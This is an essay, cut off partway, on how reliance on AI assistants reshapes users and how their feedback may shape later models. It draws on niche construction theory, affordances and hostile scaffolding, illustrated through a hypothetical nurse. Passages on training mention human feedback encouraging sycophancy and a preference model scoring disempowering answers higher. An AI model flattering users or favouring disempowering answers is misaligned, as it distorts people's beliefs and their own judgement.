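# How dependence on AI systems reshapes people, and how changed people reshape AI training

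## What it means to call an AI system an environment

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. People ask it to draft a letter, explain a blood test or plan a route. To call it an environment, and not just a tool, is to claim that people who use it every day adapt to it, roughly as animals adapt to the place where they live. Companies may then build the next assistant partly from material that these changed people supply. This would create a user-training loop, in which a system changes its users and their data shapes the next system.

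Suppose an ordinary district nurse moved to a new city last year. The assistant on her phone plans the order of her visits, directs her through the streets and turns her notes into letters to doctors. In the evening she asks it about her teenage son, who has stopped talking at dinner. In the first month it saved her a little time, and she could have gone back to her old ways within days, but a year later she can't. Her manager saw how fast the letters went out and gave her two more patients a day. She took a flat on the far side of the city because she wouldn't have to learn the way. She also let a weekly call lapse with an old colleague she used to talk to about their children. None of these changes was a decision about the assistant, but they all depend on her continuing to have it.

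Putting a hammer away leaves the house unchanged, but without the assistant, the nurse could no longer combine her current workload, address and evenings. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes a similar effect across a whole market. Once a technical platform catches on, its apps, accessories and connected users reinforce one another, and leaving becomes hard.

Nobody knows how many people live like the nurse, but a very large number might. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026. The number of distinct people is probably lower. In a footnote to a 2025 study, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), researchers at OpenAI and several universities acknowledge that a person can be counted twice if they have two accounts or visit from two devices without logging in. It is unclear whether OpenAI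 still counts users this way.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, based on data from 2025, sorts three-quarters of conversations under practical guidance, information or writing. It classes 49% of messages as "Asking", where the person wanted advice or information more than a finished piece of work. The same uses still led in 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, although requests involving images and other media were growing fastest. Weekly use is a poor measure of dependence, because some of the 1.2 billion weekly users opened the program only once.

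### Niches, dams and chairs

The terms for describing the nurse's situation come from biology and psychology. In ecology, a niche is the stable pattern of relations between an organism, with its abilities and needs, and its environment. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) includes in its definition an organism's physical and social surroundings, its goals and the constraints on it. A University of St Andrews guide to the subject quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's example that stones are part of a thrush's environment and tree bark is part of a woodpecker's, although both birds could reach both. By the same reasoning, the nurse and a neighbour who owns no smartphone occupy different niches even though they live on the same street.

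Niche construction is the process by which organisms alter their own or others' niches and so change the pressures they face. The stock example is the beaver. A beaver dams a stream and a lake forms behind the dam. The lake changes how nutrients circulate, how dead matter decays and which plants grow along the bank. The beaver now has to make its living in these new conditions, so natural selection acts differently on many of its other traits, including ones that have nothing to do with building. Evolution produced the dam-building, and the dam then steers the evolution of the beaver. The constructor need not intend any of this, or benefit from it. By-products count, and the St Andrews guide raises the possibility that even beaver dung has evolutionary effects. Nor does construction require building anything. An animal that migrates has altered its niche, because it has altered its relation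 to its surroundings. (Beavers evolve over many generations while people adjust to software in months, so the comparison needs some care.)

Ecological inheritance is the altered environment that one generation leaves to the next. Beaver families often maintain a dam for decades, which can be much longer than one beaver lives, so the young grow up beside a lake they did not make. A child who started school in 2026 is in much the same position, growing up with chatbots that an earlier generation made.

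An affordance is a possibility for action that an environment offers to a being with particular abilities. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea in the 1970s. In an example from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a chair affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) therefore locates the affordance in the relationship between the object and the person. *Cognitive Affordances in Visualization* (2025) traces how later writers extended the term from bodily actions to mental ones. It also describes the design researcher William Gaver's distinction between affordances that people can perceive, hidden ones that they miss, and false ones that only seem to be there. The assistant affords the nurse a letter that she does not have to compose. It may also present a false affordance, since a fluent answer about a drug dose looks reliable even when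 the dose is wrong.

Scaffolding is external structure that changes the mental demands of a task. The printed headings on the nurse's visit form are scaffolding because she doesn't have to remember what to record. Some scaffolding is removed once the learner can manage alone, and some is permanent. Scaffolding can also work against the person who relies on it, which philosophers call hostile scaffolding.

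Using such help is a form of cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task, such as remembering or reasoning, to something outside the head. Writing a shopping list is a simple example. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) places offloading within older research on distributed cognition, which holds that when people coordinate with tools, notations and one another, part of the thinking moves into their surroundings. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) goes much further, arguing that an assistant becomes part of its user's mind if the two adapt to each other, the assistant does the same job as some mental function, and the two are causally coupled. Calling the assistant an environment doesn't require accepting that claim, because the nurse's habits can form around an assistant that stays entirely outside her mind.

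People who offload a task for long enough may lose the skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. The nurse wrote her own letters for ten years, and if she now struggles to write one unaided, she has been deskilled. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start, as when she never learned the streets of her new city. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same person twice. For never-skilling there is no earlier score, so they need to compare the person with similar people who learned without the tool.

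Neither is bad by definition. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere of conversations with Claude, does not treat people who have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars as any less in charge of their lives. It counts a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. By that standard, the nurse's ignorance of the streets is probably harmless, but losing the ability to work out what she thinks about her son would not be.

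### How a chatbot is made

Everything so far runs from the machine to the person. The path back runs through training.

Developers start with a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. During pre-training, the developers run the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, their software adjusts the numbers to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting model continues text very well but is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

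Human choices come next. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the preference model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual formula the gap between two scores, *d*, sets the predicted chance that a person would pick the higher-scoring answer:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Once these predictions are good enough, the preference model can replace the people. The chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the software adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. This cycle repeats without a person reading each answer.

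The score is therefore an estimate of what a person would pick, usually just after reading. Sharma and colleagues note that most collections of human choices record such short-term preferences, which may differ from what serves a person over years. They also mention the known problem that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy.

Developers now also use other signals. They write principles for the model's conduct in a document called a constitution or model specification, and have models generate training examples from it. When software can check an answer, for example by running tests on code, developers can reward correct answers directly. But Sharma and colleagues describe human feedback as still central to this later training.

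The share of that feedback that comes from ordinary users also matters for the loop. Companies have often paid raters to compare answers, and a paid rater who follows written instructions is in a very different position from the nurse who taps a thumbs-up. The nurse might also influence a later model in other ways. She might publish something she wrote with the assistant's help, and a developer might collect it for pre-training. Her conversations might go into training directly, if the company's terms allow it. The paid raters presumably use assistants too, as do the staff who write the principles.

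### Three claims

The loop joins three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

1. AI use changes people, in their skills, habits, beliefs or preferences.
2. Changed people produce different data and feedback from what they would otherwise have produced.
3. That data changes what developers train later systems to do.

Biologists draw similar distinctions about beavers. The St Andrews guide gives separate tests for whether an organism has significantly modified its environment, whether the modification alters the selection pressures on some population, and whether that population has evolved in response. A beaver's dam across a stream meets the first test, but it doesn't by itself show whether the other two are met.

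If AI use changed people but nothing they wrote or rated reached a training run, assistants would be an environment in the way that climate is for a single farmer, who adapts to it without affecting it. If user data reached training but AI use had not changed the users, developers would be fitting a product to existing tastes. Even if all three claims hold, the cycle need not keep amplifying these changes. Wasps and bees warm their nests in the cold and cool them with drops of water in the heat. Similarly, users who grow tired of flattery could mark it down until developers train it out.

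Experiments give the most direct evidence that AI use changes people. A researcher randomly assigns participants to work with or without an assistant, then takes the assistant away and tests everybody. Random assignment means that a difference between the groups can't be explained by weaker writers being keener to use the assistant. But an afternoon in a study is much shorter than the nurse's year. Studies of people at work cover longer periods and real stakes, but employers tend to change staffing, targets and software together, which makes it hard to tell which change had which effect.

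Records of chatbot use are vast and realistic, but they end when the conversation does. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, but privacy restrictions limited them to studying each transcript on its own, so they often could not see what a user later believed or did. They therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a user to form distorted beliefs, make inauthentic value judgements or act against their values.

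To show that changed people produce different data, researchers would ideally follow the same people over time, with some record of how they wrote and rated before. Without that, a trend is hard to interpret. Among Claude conversations on which users had left feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have changed, or different users may have started leaving feedback, and the study does not settle on a cause. It also found that these conversations received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This matters for the loop because it concerns what people reward, but it does not show that assistants taught them to reward it. People may have liked being told they were right before they ever used an assistant.

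The claim about later systems needs evidence from training. The cleanest test is to train two copies of one model on different feedback and compare the results. Outsiders can do this with openly available models, but they can't see which user data went into a commercial product unless the company discloses it. Testing a preference model is a partial substitute. Sharma and colleagues used artificial prompts to test one that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more disempowerment potential. A training signal can therefore favour such answers even when its developers intended something else. This test can't show whether the human choices behind the signal came from people whom earlier assistants had already changed.

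Mathematical modelers assume some version of all three claims, assign numbers to them and calculate whether users and systems stabilize or keep changing, so the results depend heavily on the numbers chosen. Arguments about the long run have even less evidence behind them, because they concern people who will never have known life without assistants, and the oldest of those people are now about four.

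## What niche construction and affordance theory say about AI

Niche construction theory grew out of dissatisfaction with the way biologists explained the fit between animals and their surroundings for most of the twentieth century. They described a one-way process in which natural selection favoured the animals whose inherited traits coped best with problems such as cold or a shortage of food. As late as 1992, the biologist George Williams wrote that "organisms adapt to their environments, never vice versa."

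Lewontin had already put the objection into two lines of mathematics in 1983. Let *O* stand for the state of the organisms and *E* for the state of their environment, and write d/dt for how fast each one changes. The older view amounts to:

d*O*/dt = f(*O*, *E*)

d*E*/dt = g(*E*)

Organisms change in a way that depends on themselves and on their environment, while the environment changes on its own. Lewontin replaced the second line with:

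d*E*/dt = g(*O*, *E*)

The equations differ by one letter, but that difference means nobody can work out the future of the organisms or the environment separately. *What's new about niche construction theory?*, a guide by the theory's advocates, concedes that the equations can mislead by suggesting that other biologists had failed to notice animals changing their surroundings, which Lewontin never meant to imply.

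The same notation fits the user-training loop. If *O* stands for users, with their skills and habits, and *E* for the assistants available to them, Lewontin's first line represents the claim that AI use changes people. The *O* in his second line represents the claim that people change later systems through their data.

John Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" in 1988. In 2003 he, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman published *Niche Construction: The Neglected Process in Evolution*, the book that most later writers start from. As Aaby and Ramsey summarise it in *Three Kinds of Niche Construction*, the book divides an organism into features, such as fur, and its environment into factors, such as cold. A selection pressure is a factor acting on a feature. The niche is the sum of all the selection pressures on a population, and an organism constructs its niche when it changes how its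 features relate to the factors in its environment. This idea of a niche counts only what affects survival and reproduction. It is therefore narrower than the stable pattern of relations that philosophers of technology have in mind, and much of the later argument depends on that difference.

Richard Dawkins had already explained the beaver's dam as an extended phenotype, an adaptation outside the animal's body. Beavers with genes for better dams leave more young, so those genes spread. Advocates of niche construction consider this explanation incomplete because it leaves out ecological inheritance and the effects of the dam's lake on the beaver's other traits and on other species. In their mathematical models, a population can keep evolving for a while after the original selection pressure has stopped.

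Organisms that change their environment can also face less selection pressure to change themselves. Earthworms descend from freshwater worms and still have much the same physiology after millions of years on land. They manage because they process the soil in ways that let them draw in water more easily. Similarly, the nurse's AI assistant lets her live in an unfamiliar city while knowing no more about it than a newcomer.

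Learned behaviour can also start the process. The standard example is dairy farming, which is learned rather than genetically determined. Gene variants that let adults digest milk sugar are common in populations with a long history of dairying, and a comparison across cultures found that the dairying came first. But later work found that northern Europeans drank milk for thousands of years before such a variant became common there, so it can't have given its carriers an overwhelming advantage from the start.

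Biologists still disagree about whether niche construction is a cause of evolution in its own right. Aaby and Ramsey distinguish two readings of the theory. On the revisionary reading, niche construction operates in parallel with natural selection and changes how evolution works. On the supplementary reading, it helps explain some adaptations that the usual accounts explain poorly. They favour the supplementary reading, which is enough for applying the theory to AI.

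### Three mechanisms and four timescales

*Rethinking Disruptive Technologies*, a philosophical paper that applies the theory to technology, lists three mechanisms of niche construction. An organism can alter its environment, as a bird does by building a nest. It can move, as a migrating animal does. Or it can conform, adjusting its own body or behaviour to its environment, as some animals do when they time their breeding to the food supply.

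The 2003 book recognised only two kinds of niche construction: altering the environment and moving to a new one. Aaby and Ramsey call this arbitrary, since a niche is a relation between an organism and its environment, and an organism can change that relation by changing itself. As a lion grows, it becomes able to hunt healthy adult wildebeest, although the wildebeest haven't changed. They also point out that animals can change their relations with one another without moving. When some meerkats stand guard, the rest of the group can feed without constantly looking up. The nurse made this kind of change when she let the weekly call to her old colleague lapse.

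*Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* sorts these processes by how long they take. In a single moment, a notification breaks someone's concentration. Over a lifetime, a person develops stable ways of remembering, working and dealing with other people. Over several generations, groups change their institutions and concepts. For example, the mechanical ventilator kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working, so doctors needed the concept of brain death. Over evolutionary time, a technology can change genes as well as customs. Fire, the paper's example, altered human diets and bodies and gave people longer evenings together.

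The nurse's assistant can illustrate all of these combinations except the genetic ones. The entries for several generations are guesses about what could happen.

| Timescale | Altering the environment | Moving | Conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moment | She props the phone on a patient's table so that it can take notes | She goes out to the car, where the signal is better, to ask it a question | She speaks in short sentences because it transcribes them better |
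| A lifetime | She throws out her paper files and her street atlas | She takes the flat on the far side of the city | She stops memorising routes and gets better at spotting errors in drafts |
| Several generations | Clinics design rounds and forms on the assumption that every nurse has an assistant | Nurses as a group live further from their patients | New nurses learn to check letters and never learn to write them |
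| Genetic evolution | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

Genetic change would require people with certain inherited variants to have more children because of how they respond to AI, and this would have to continue for many generations. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* leaves genes out of its case studies because most of the technologies in current debates are too recent.

Even evolution that biologists consider fast is much slower than changes in software. *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (Laland and Brown, 2006) cites a review of 63 studies of natural selection in 62 species. The median selection gradient, which measures how strongly reproductive success depends on a trait, was 0.16. In the simplest model, a trait's average shifts each generation by this gradient times the heritable share of the trait's variation. If a quarter of the variation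 is heritable, the shift is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04 standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation then takes 25 generations, the figure Laland and Brown give, or about 500 years for humans, whereas ChatGPT is four years old. The calculation also assumes that selection acts in the same direction throughout, which seems unlikely when companies change the environment every few months.

The timescales are nested, and *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* argues that a change in a broad niche always constrains the narrower niches inside it, while a change in a narrow niche may not affect anything beyond it. This describes the nurse's position fairly well, since a new model can change her working day overnight, but her thumbs-up is only one of an enormous number.

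One earthworm does very little to a field, but according to *What's new about niche construction theory?*, small individual effects add up when organisms repeat an activity, many of them do it in a similar way, and the results last. Users' ratings could add up in the same way if AI use shifted many people's preferences in the same direction and developers trained on the combined ratings. If AI use made some people want more flattery and others less, the shifts would largely cancel out.

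### When a technology overturns a niche

*Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* defines a technological niche disruption as a dynamic process, brought about through technology, that interrupts or overturns the current niche of a person or group. The change must be large enough that the people affected have to find new ways of relating to their surroundings. No technology is disruptive in itself. An AI assistant that drafts letters might overturn the working life of a medical secretary but barely affect a surgeon who has always dictated letters to a secretary.

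Disruption comes in degrees, and the paper measures it along five dimensions. It takes four of them from the philosopher Jeroen Hopster:

- **Depth** is how far a technology reaches into basic concepts, norms and abilities. Generative AI, for instance, unsettles what it means to be an author.
- **Range** is the number of areas of life affected, which for AI include healthcare, education, science and personal relationships.
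- **Pace** is how fast the technology changes compared with how fast people can make sense of it.
- **Reversibility** is whether people can easily undo the effects.

The paper adds meaningfulness, or how much the change affects people's understanding of themselves. Its example is whether a person can have a genuine romantic relationship with an AI system.

The paper suggests that generative AI may be particularly disruptive on all five. It gives examples but no scale or threshold, so two careful readers could disagree about any of the ratings. Its treatment of reversibility is the least convincing. The claim that AI's impact is unlikely to reverse is plausible for a whole society, but the nurse might relearn the streets in a few months.

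The definition also fits a sudden shock better than gradual change. The nurse's niche changed in small steps, each of which she accepted, and no single step overturned it. She would face a sudden shock if she lost the assistant, for example because her employer cancelled the subscription.

Disruption can help people whose old niche was harming them. The paper's example is assistive technology, which may suit disabled people better than what it replaces. The transition is always a burden, however, and the paper argues that harm often depends less on the technology than on whether people have the resources and abilities to adapt. Without these, all three mechanisms can fail. Moving away takes money and freedom from family duties. Conforming takes skills and access to the tool. Altering the environment takes power over it, and most people inherit technologies that somebody else designed. Giving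 up a technology can be just as hard once banking or work depends on it. Some designs are hostile scaffolding, meaning they push people to adapt in ways that serve another party, but unequal harm can also be unintended.

After a year, an agency nurse who uses the same program might have quite different skills from the first nurse. If the first nurse has a permanent contract and can refuse the extra patients, she can spend the time she saves writing the difficult letters herself. The agency nurse is paid per visit and loses shifts if she refuses work, so she sends the program's drafts unedited.

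The argument is plausible, but the paper supports it with cases from other technologies, mainly image-based abuse through smartphones and the effects of carrying guns. It does not compare groups of AI users. Resources could also have the opposite effect, since someone with money can hand more tasks to machines. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare people who use an assistant equally often but have different amounts of control over their work.

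### How an assistant changes what people notice

Gibson suggested that a niche is a set of affordances, because "niche" describes how an animal lives more than where it lives. He also held that an affordance doesn't change as a person's needs change, so a postbox affords posting a letter even to someone who has no letter to post.

His successors disagreed about where an affordance is located. Some treated it as a property of the environment that exists before any animal uses it, just as sugar is soluble before anyone drops it in water. The philosopher Anthony Chemero argued in 2003 that an affordance is a relation between a feature of the environment and an ability of the organism. On his account, an affordance can disappear while the environment stays the same. If the nurse loses the ability to compose a letter, a blank page no longer affords her one, so deskilling has changed her niche.

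In a 2014 paper, Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein tied affordances to a "form of life", meaning a group's shared and fairly stable practices. A blank page affords a referral letter because a community of people write such letters and know how to read them. If one nurse loses the skill, the page still affords the letter as long as enough of her colleagues keep theirs. Rietveld and Kiverstein also distinguish this landscape of possibilities from the few that draw a particular person to act at a particular moment.

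An AI assistant can add to the actions available to a person and make some actions stand out while others fade. It can change which actions stand out even when the person isn't using it. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* describes a similar effect in people who carry guns. Drawing on an analysis by the philosopher Jussi Saarinen, it reports that many people arm themselves to feel safer, but that carrying a gun makes their surroundings seem more dangerous, even while the gun stays in its holster.

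Now suppose the nurse's phone is at the bottom of her bag. A patient's daughter asks how three new medicines fit with the old ones. A few years ago the nurse would have worked it out on paper. Today she thinks of asking the assistant later and says she'll ring back. That same afternoon she agrees to visit a patient in a district she has never seen, which she would once have avoided. She attempts less in the first case and more in the second, without touching the phone in either. A usage log would record the question she typed that evening, but not that she had skipped working out the answer herself.

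*Types of niche construction* describes experiential niche construction, in which organisms alter their experience of an environment without changing the environment. To test whether AI assistants have this effect, researchers could give people a set of tasks with no AI available, tell half of the people that they would have it later, and record which tasks each group attempts.

### What may be new about generative AI

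People have long offloaded mental work onto paper, clocks and calculators, so a theory that covers all of these needs a reason to single out AI. *Technology Design for Epistemic Niche Construction in the AI Era* proposes three features that set generative AI apart from earlier tools for thinking: representational opacity, generativity and substrate asymmetry. The paper focuses on the part of a niche that supports knowledge work, including people's tools, practices and values. It argues that each feature produces its own kind of feedback, which can enrich or erode that part of the niche.

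On a plain reading, representational opacity means that users can't inspect how the system represents what it appears to know. The nurse can see that her old street atlas lacks a new estate, but she can't check the assistant for gaps in the same way. Generativity is the capacity to produce new material, whereas a notebook contains only what its owner wrote. Substrate asymmetry presumably refers to the physical difference between brains and computers, which may lead them to fail in different situations.

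Generativity seems newer than opacity or a different substrate. Few people know what happens inside a pocket calculator, which is also made of silicon. Generativity also matters most for the loop, because the assistant's output can join the writing that other people learn from and developers train on. *The dynamics of cultural systems* points to a related difference. Language models succeed partly because they capture which beliefs, words and tastes go together in a culture, and they now filter and recombine that material for people in the same culture. Unlike a beaver's dam, an assistant is built largely out of things that people have written.

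### Do people fall behind the environments they build?

Some evolutionary psychologists think humans are poorly adapted to their present environment, because human minds evolved among small groups of hunter-gatherers and technology has since changed the environment far faster than humans can evolve. Laland and Brown call this the adaptive-lag hypothesis. They accept that every species lags a little behind its environment, but give three reasons to doubt that the human lag is unusually large.

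Laland and Brown argue first that humans build their world to suit themselves. A cup fits a human hand and mouth and is of little use to most other animals. Clothes and fires kept the temperature around early humans fairly steady, so a changing climate put less pressure on their bodies. Biologists call this kind of buffering counteractive niche construction. When building creates a new problem, people usually solve it by building something else. Disease spread in early towns, and their inhabitants eventually dug drains and treated the water. If culture fails to solve the problem, natural selection can act on genes. Laland and Brown's example is West African yam farmers, whose clearings collected standing water in which mosquitoes bred. The resulting malaria favoured a gene variant that causes sickle-cell disease in people with two copies but protects those with one. Later genetic evidence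 suggests that the variant was already common in parts of Africa long before farming, so the example is weaker than it seemed in 2006.

Laland and Brown cite population growth as evidence that modern behaviour is not mostly maladaptive. If it were, they argue, the human population should be shrinking, but it has grown rapidly since the invention of farming. They allow for exceptions, such as the taste for salt, fat and sugar, which probably helped when these were scarce and now causes disease.

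Only part of this carries over to AI. Laland and Brown expect construction to benefit those who build and those who buy. But a company builds an AI assistant, an employer may buy it, and the person who lives with its effects may be neither. Cultural repair is the most relevant of their three reasons, and genetic repair will be irrelevant for centuries. A nursing school that noticed its students couldn't write letters could bring back a written exam within a year. But someone has to notice the problem first, and towns lived with foul water for a very long time before they had drains.

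A bigger problem is that Laland and Brown use population growth to measure how well humans have adapted. Population growth measures reproduction, and a person can lose the ability to reason through a hard decision and still have children. Birth rates have also fallen in much of the world since 2006, so the measure looks less reassuring than it did. Laland and Brown give a good reason to doubt that humans are helpless in surroundings they didn't evolve in, but they don't show that people who adapt to AI will be wiser or more capable. The exception they allow may be the closest parallel to AI, because agreement from other people used to be hard to get and an assistant can supply it at any hour.

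### Is the concept too broad?

Dawkins objected in 2004 that niche construction lumps together changes that are adaptations, like a beaver's dam, and changes that are mere by-products of living. He called the temptation to use the term for by-products "little short of pernicious." Other critics add that every organism alters its surroundings by breathing, so if the term includes such changes, it applies to all organisms.

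The problem is worse in the social sciences, where writers often drop the requirement that the altered environment feed back into evolution. They are then saying only that people and their surroundings change each other. Critics suggest deleting the term from a sentence to see whether any meaning is lost. For example, "Nurses have reorganised their work through cultural niche construction" means the same as "Nurses have reorganised their work."

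The theory may also be compatible with any evidence. *Niche construction in the human sciences*, another guide by advocates, presents the origins of farming as a success for the theory. But Laland and the archaeologist Michael O'Brien used niche construction to argue that farming should arise when wild food is scarce, while the archaeologist Bruce Smith used it to argue that farming arose where food was plentiful. If both conclusions follow from the theory, finding out which is true can't confirm it.

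Aaby and Ramsey reply that natural selection is everywhere too, and that niche construction, like selection, is sometimes weak enough to ignore and sometimes strong enough to explain how a species evolved. *What's new about niche construction theory?* likewise recommends ignoring changes that fade at once or that stronger processes overwhelm. Ramsey and Fábregas-Tejeda present the most expansive version of the theory in *The Matrix Account of Niche Construction*. They distinguish nine forms of niche construction, including some that work through chance or an organism's development instead of selection, but they exclude anything an organism does that has no effect on evolution.

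These replies work reasonably well in biology because evolution provides a common measure of what matters. AI has had no known effect on human evolution, so by the strict definition it has not constructed a human niche. Applying the theory to AI requires another form of feedback in place of genes.

*Niche construction in the human sciences* describes a case of niche construction without genetic change. In a model by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman, a norm in favour of more education spreads, a preference for smaller families follows, and the birth rate drops. One custom alters the conditions under which another spreads, which gives a workable rule for AI. A nurse who asks an AI system for directions is just using it. If her manager sees the time saved and raises everyone's caseload, the change affects which ways of working her colleagues can keep up, and the term "niche construction" begins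 to apply.

### What the theory predicts that talk of habit does not

One could describe most of the nurse's situation as a habit. People form habits through repetition and can break them. If habit were the whole explanation, the effects of AI should be concentrated in people who use it and should shrink once they stop.

Niche construction, by contrast, suggests that AI use should change people who don't use AI, just as a beaver's lake changes life for species that never built a dam. If one of the nurse's colleagues still wrote every letter herself, she would face the same higher caseload and might drop her longer conversations with patients to keep up. Giving up AI should also restore less than one would expect. If the nurse stopped using the assistant tomorrow, she would still have the extra patients and the distant flat. The changes should also spread to matters unrelated to the original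 task, as they did to her friendship with her old colleague.

Researchers could test the first of these by comparing non-users in workplaces where most people have adopted AI with non-users in workplaces where few have. If the two groups develop similarly over several years, habit is enough of an explanation. The theory doesn't predict how large any difference would be or whether it would be for the better, so researchers would have to measure both.

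*What's new about niche construction theory?* cites a 2020 analysis which found that natural selection is weaker and less variable when organisms regulate the conditions that cause it than when those conditions change independently of them. If the pattern holds for people and software, someone who chooses an assistant, sets it up and can keep the old version should have to change less than someone whose employer picks the program and whose supplier updates it without asking. Two people who spend the same number of hours with an assistant, or send it the same number of messages, could then adapt to very different degrees.

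## Philosophical arguments about good and bad dependence

How much someone has adapted to an AI assistant does not show whether they are worse off. A nurse who works badly when her assistant is down depends on it, but a short-sighted driver depends on glasses in much the same way, and people don't think the glasses harm him. Showing that dependence is bad takes a further argument, and philosophers have offered several.

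### The case for relying on things

Philosophers who see dependence favourably point out that people already do a lot of their thinking outside their heads. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) discuss Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if part of the world does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside a head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

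Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook, so he looks up the address there and walks to the museum too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

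Four features make the notebook a good candidate for part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically accepts what he finds, and he consciously accepted that information at some earlier time, which is why it is there. Clark and Chalmers consider the fourth debatable. The nurse's own visit notes, stored in her assistant, might have all four. A new answer about a drug lacks the fourth, because the program has just composed it. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet usually wouldn't qualify either, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, a description that fits far more people now.

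Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he accepts its entries without checking them, but this is also a weakness, because anyone who altered an entry could send him to the wrong street.

If tools can be part of a person, taking them away may harm the person. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment could sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with their body or mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies this to chatbots. It argues that systematically disrupting a chatbot people reason with requires a justification in proportion to what they lose, even if the chatbot only supports their thinking without being part of it. It adds that users can often provide evidence no one else can about whether their use extends their thinking, supports it productively or is a harmful dependency.

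The philosopher Kim Sterelny also sees dependence as normal for humans, but he doesn't count tools as part of the mind. Cooking does some of the work of digestion, but that doesn't make a saucepan part of the stomach. Sterelny considers Otto's notebook an extreme case, because one person owns it, trusts it and has fitted it to himself. He thinks the most important supports are shared and inherited from the previous generation. Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025), in *Scaffolding Bad*, agree that people have many more kinds of scaffolding than could plausibly count as extensions of the mind. Tanesini (2022), in *Scaffolding Knowledge*, argues that such supports are central to the growth of human knowledge, so philosophers should evaluate whole cognitive niches.

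On either view, if people perform worse after losing a tool, that isn't evidence of harm. Clark and Chalmers expect performance to drop, just as it would if a surgeon removed part of the brain. An experiment that takes the assistant away measures how much people depend on it.

There is also some evidence that chatbots can support users' thinking. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) examined chat logs from six kinds of task. Users contributed more constructively in conversations where the assistant supported their efforts, for example by giving feedback on an attempt or explaining its reasons. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the observed context of each conversation. This is still a correlation, and it may arise because people who want to think a problem through are the ones who ask for feedback.

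### How support can be hostile

In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett accept that scaffolding is often good for people, but argue that if external structure can help people think, someone else can build structure that exploits them. They define scaffolding neutrally, as structure that can change a task for better or worse. It is benign if the change serves the interests of the person attempting the task, and hostile if the change undermines those interests and serves another agent's.

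The same object can be benign for one task and not for another. In one of their examples, a slide rule speeds up someone's calculations but makes it harder for him to stay cheerful, because it reminds him of a cruel mathematics teacher. The slide rule still isn't hostile, because nobody gains from his bad mood.

A tool also isn't hostile just because someone else gains from it by accident. Suppose a person wastes so many hours on an attractive scheduling tool that a competitor beats them. Timms and Spurrett call the tool hostile only if the competitor was "in the loop", meaning that the competitor influenced where the tool was placed or how it worked. A competitor who recommended the tool in the hope that it would waste the person's time would count as in the loop.

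Timms and Spurrett also distinguish shallow from deep scaffolding, although the difference is one of degree. A jacket hung on the bathroom door as a reminder to dress smartly is shallow because it is only a cue. A month planner is deeper because much of the reasoning is built into its layout. Finding two free days in a row takes a glance, whereas it would be slow if the same appointments were on scraps of paper in a bag. Either kind of scaffolding can be benign or hostile. Shallow hostile scaffolding resembles tricks already known to biologists, such as a firefly's imitation of another species' mating signals to attract males and eat them. Deep hostile scaffolding gives someone else control over part of a person's reasoning.

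Timms and Spurrett's main example is the gambling machine. They don't treat losing money as proof of harm, because people may gamble for fun without expecting to win. They concentrate on the decision every player repeatedly faces about whether to stop. A player who stops also stops losing money to the casino, so at that moment the player's interests and the casino's can conflict.

Casinos record the value of each bet, how fast players press the button and when they take breaks. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system that used a player's history to predict their "pain point", the loss at which they would probably leave. Shortly before a player reached it, an employee called a Luck Ambassador would arrive with vouchers. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to subtler methods, such as adding credits directly to the machine.

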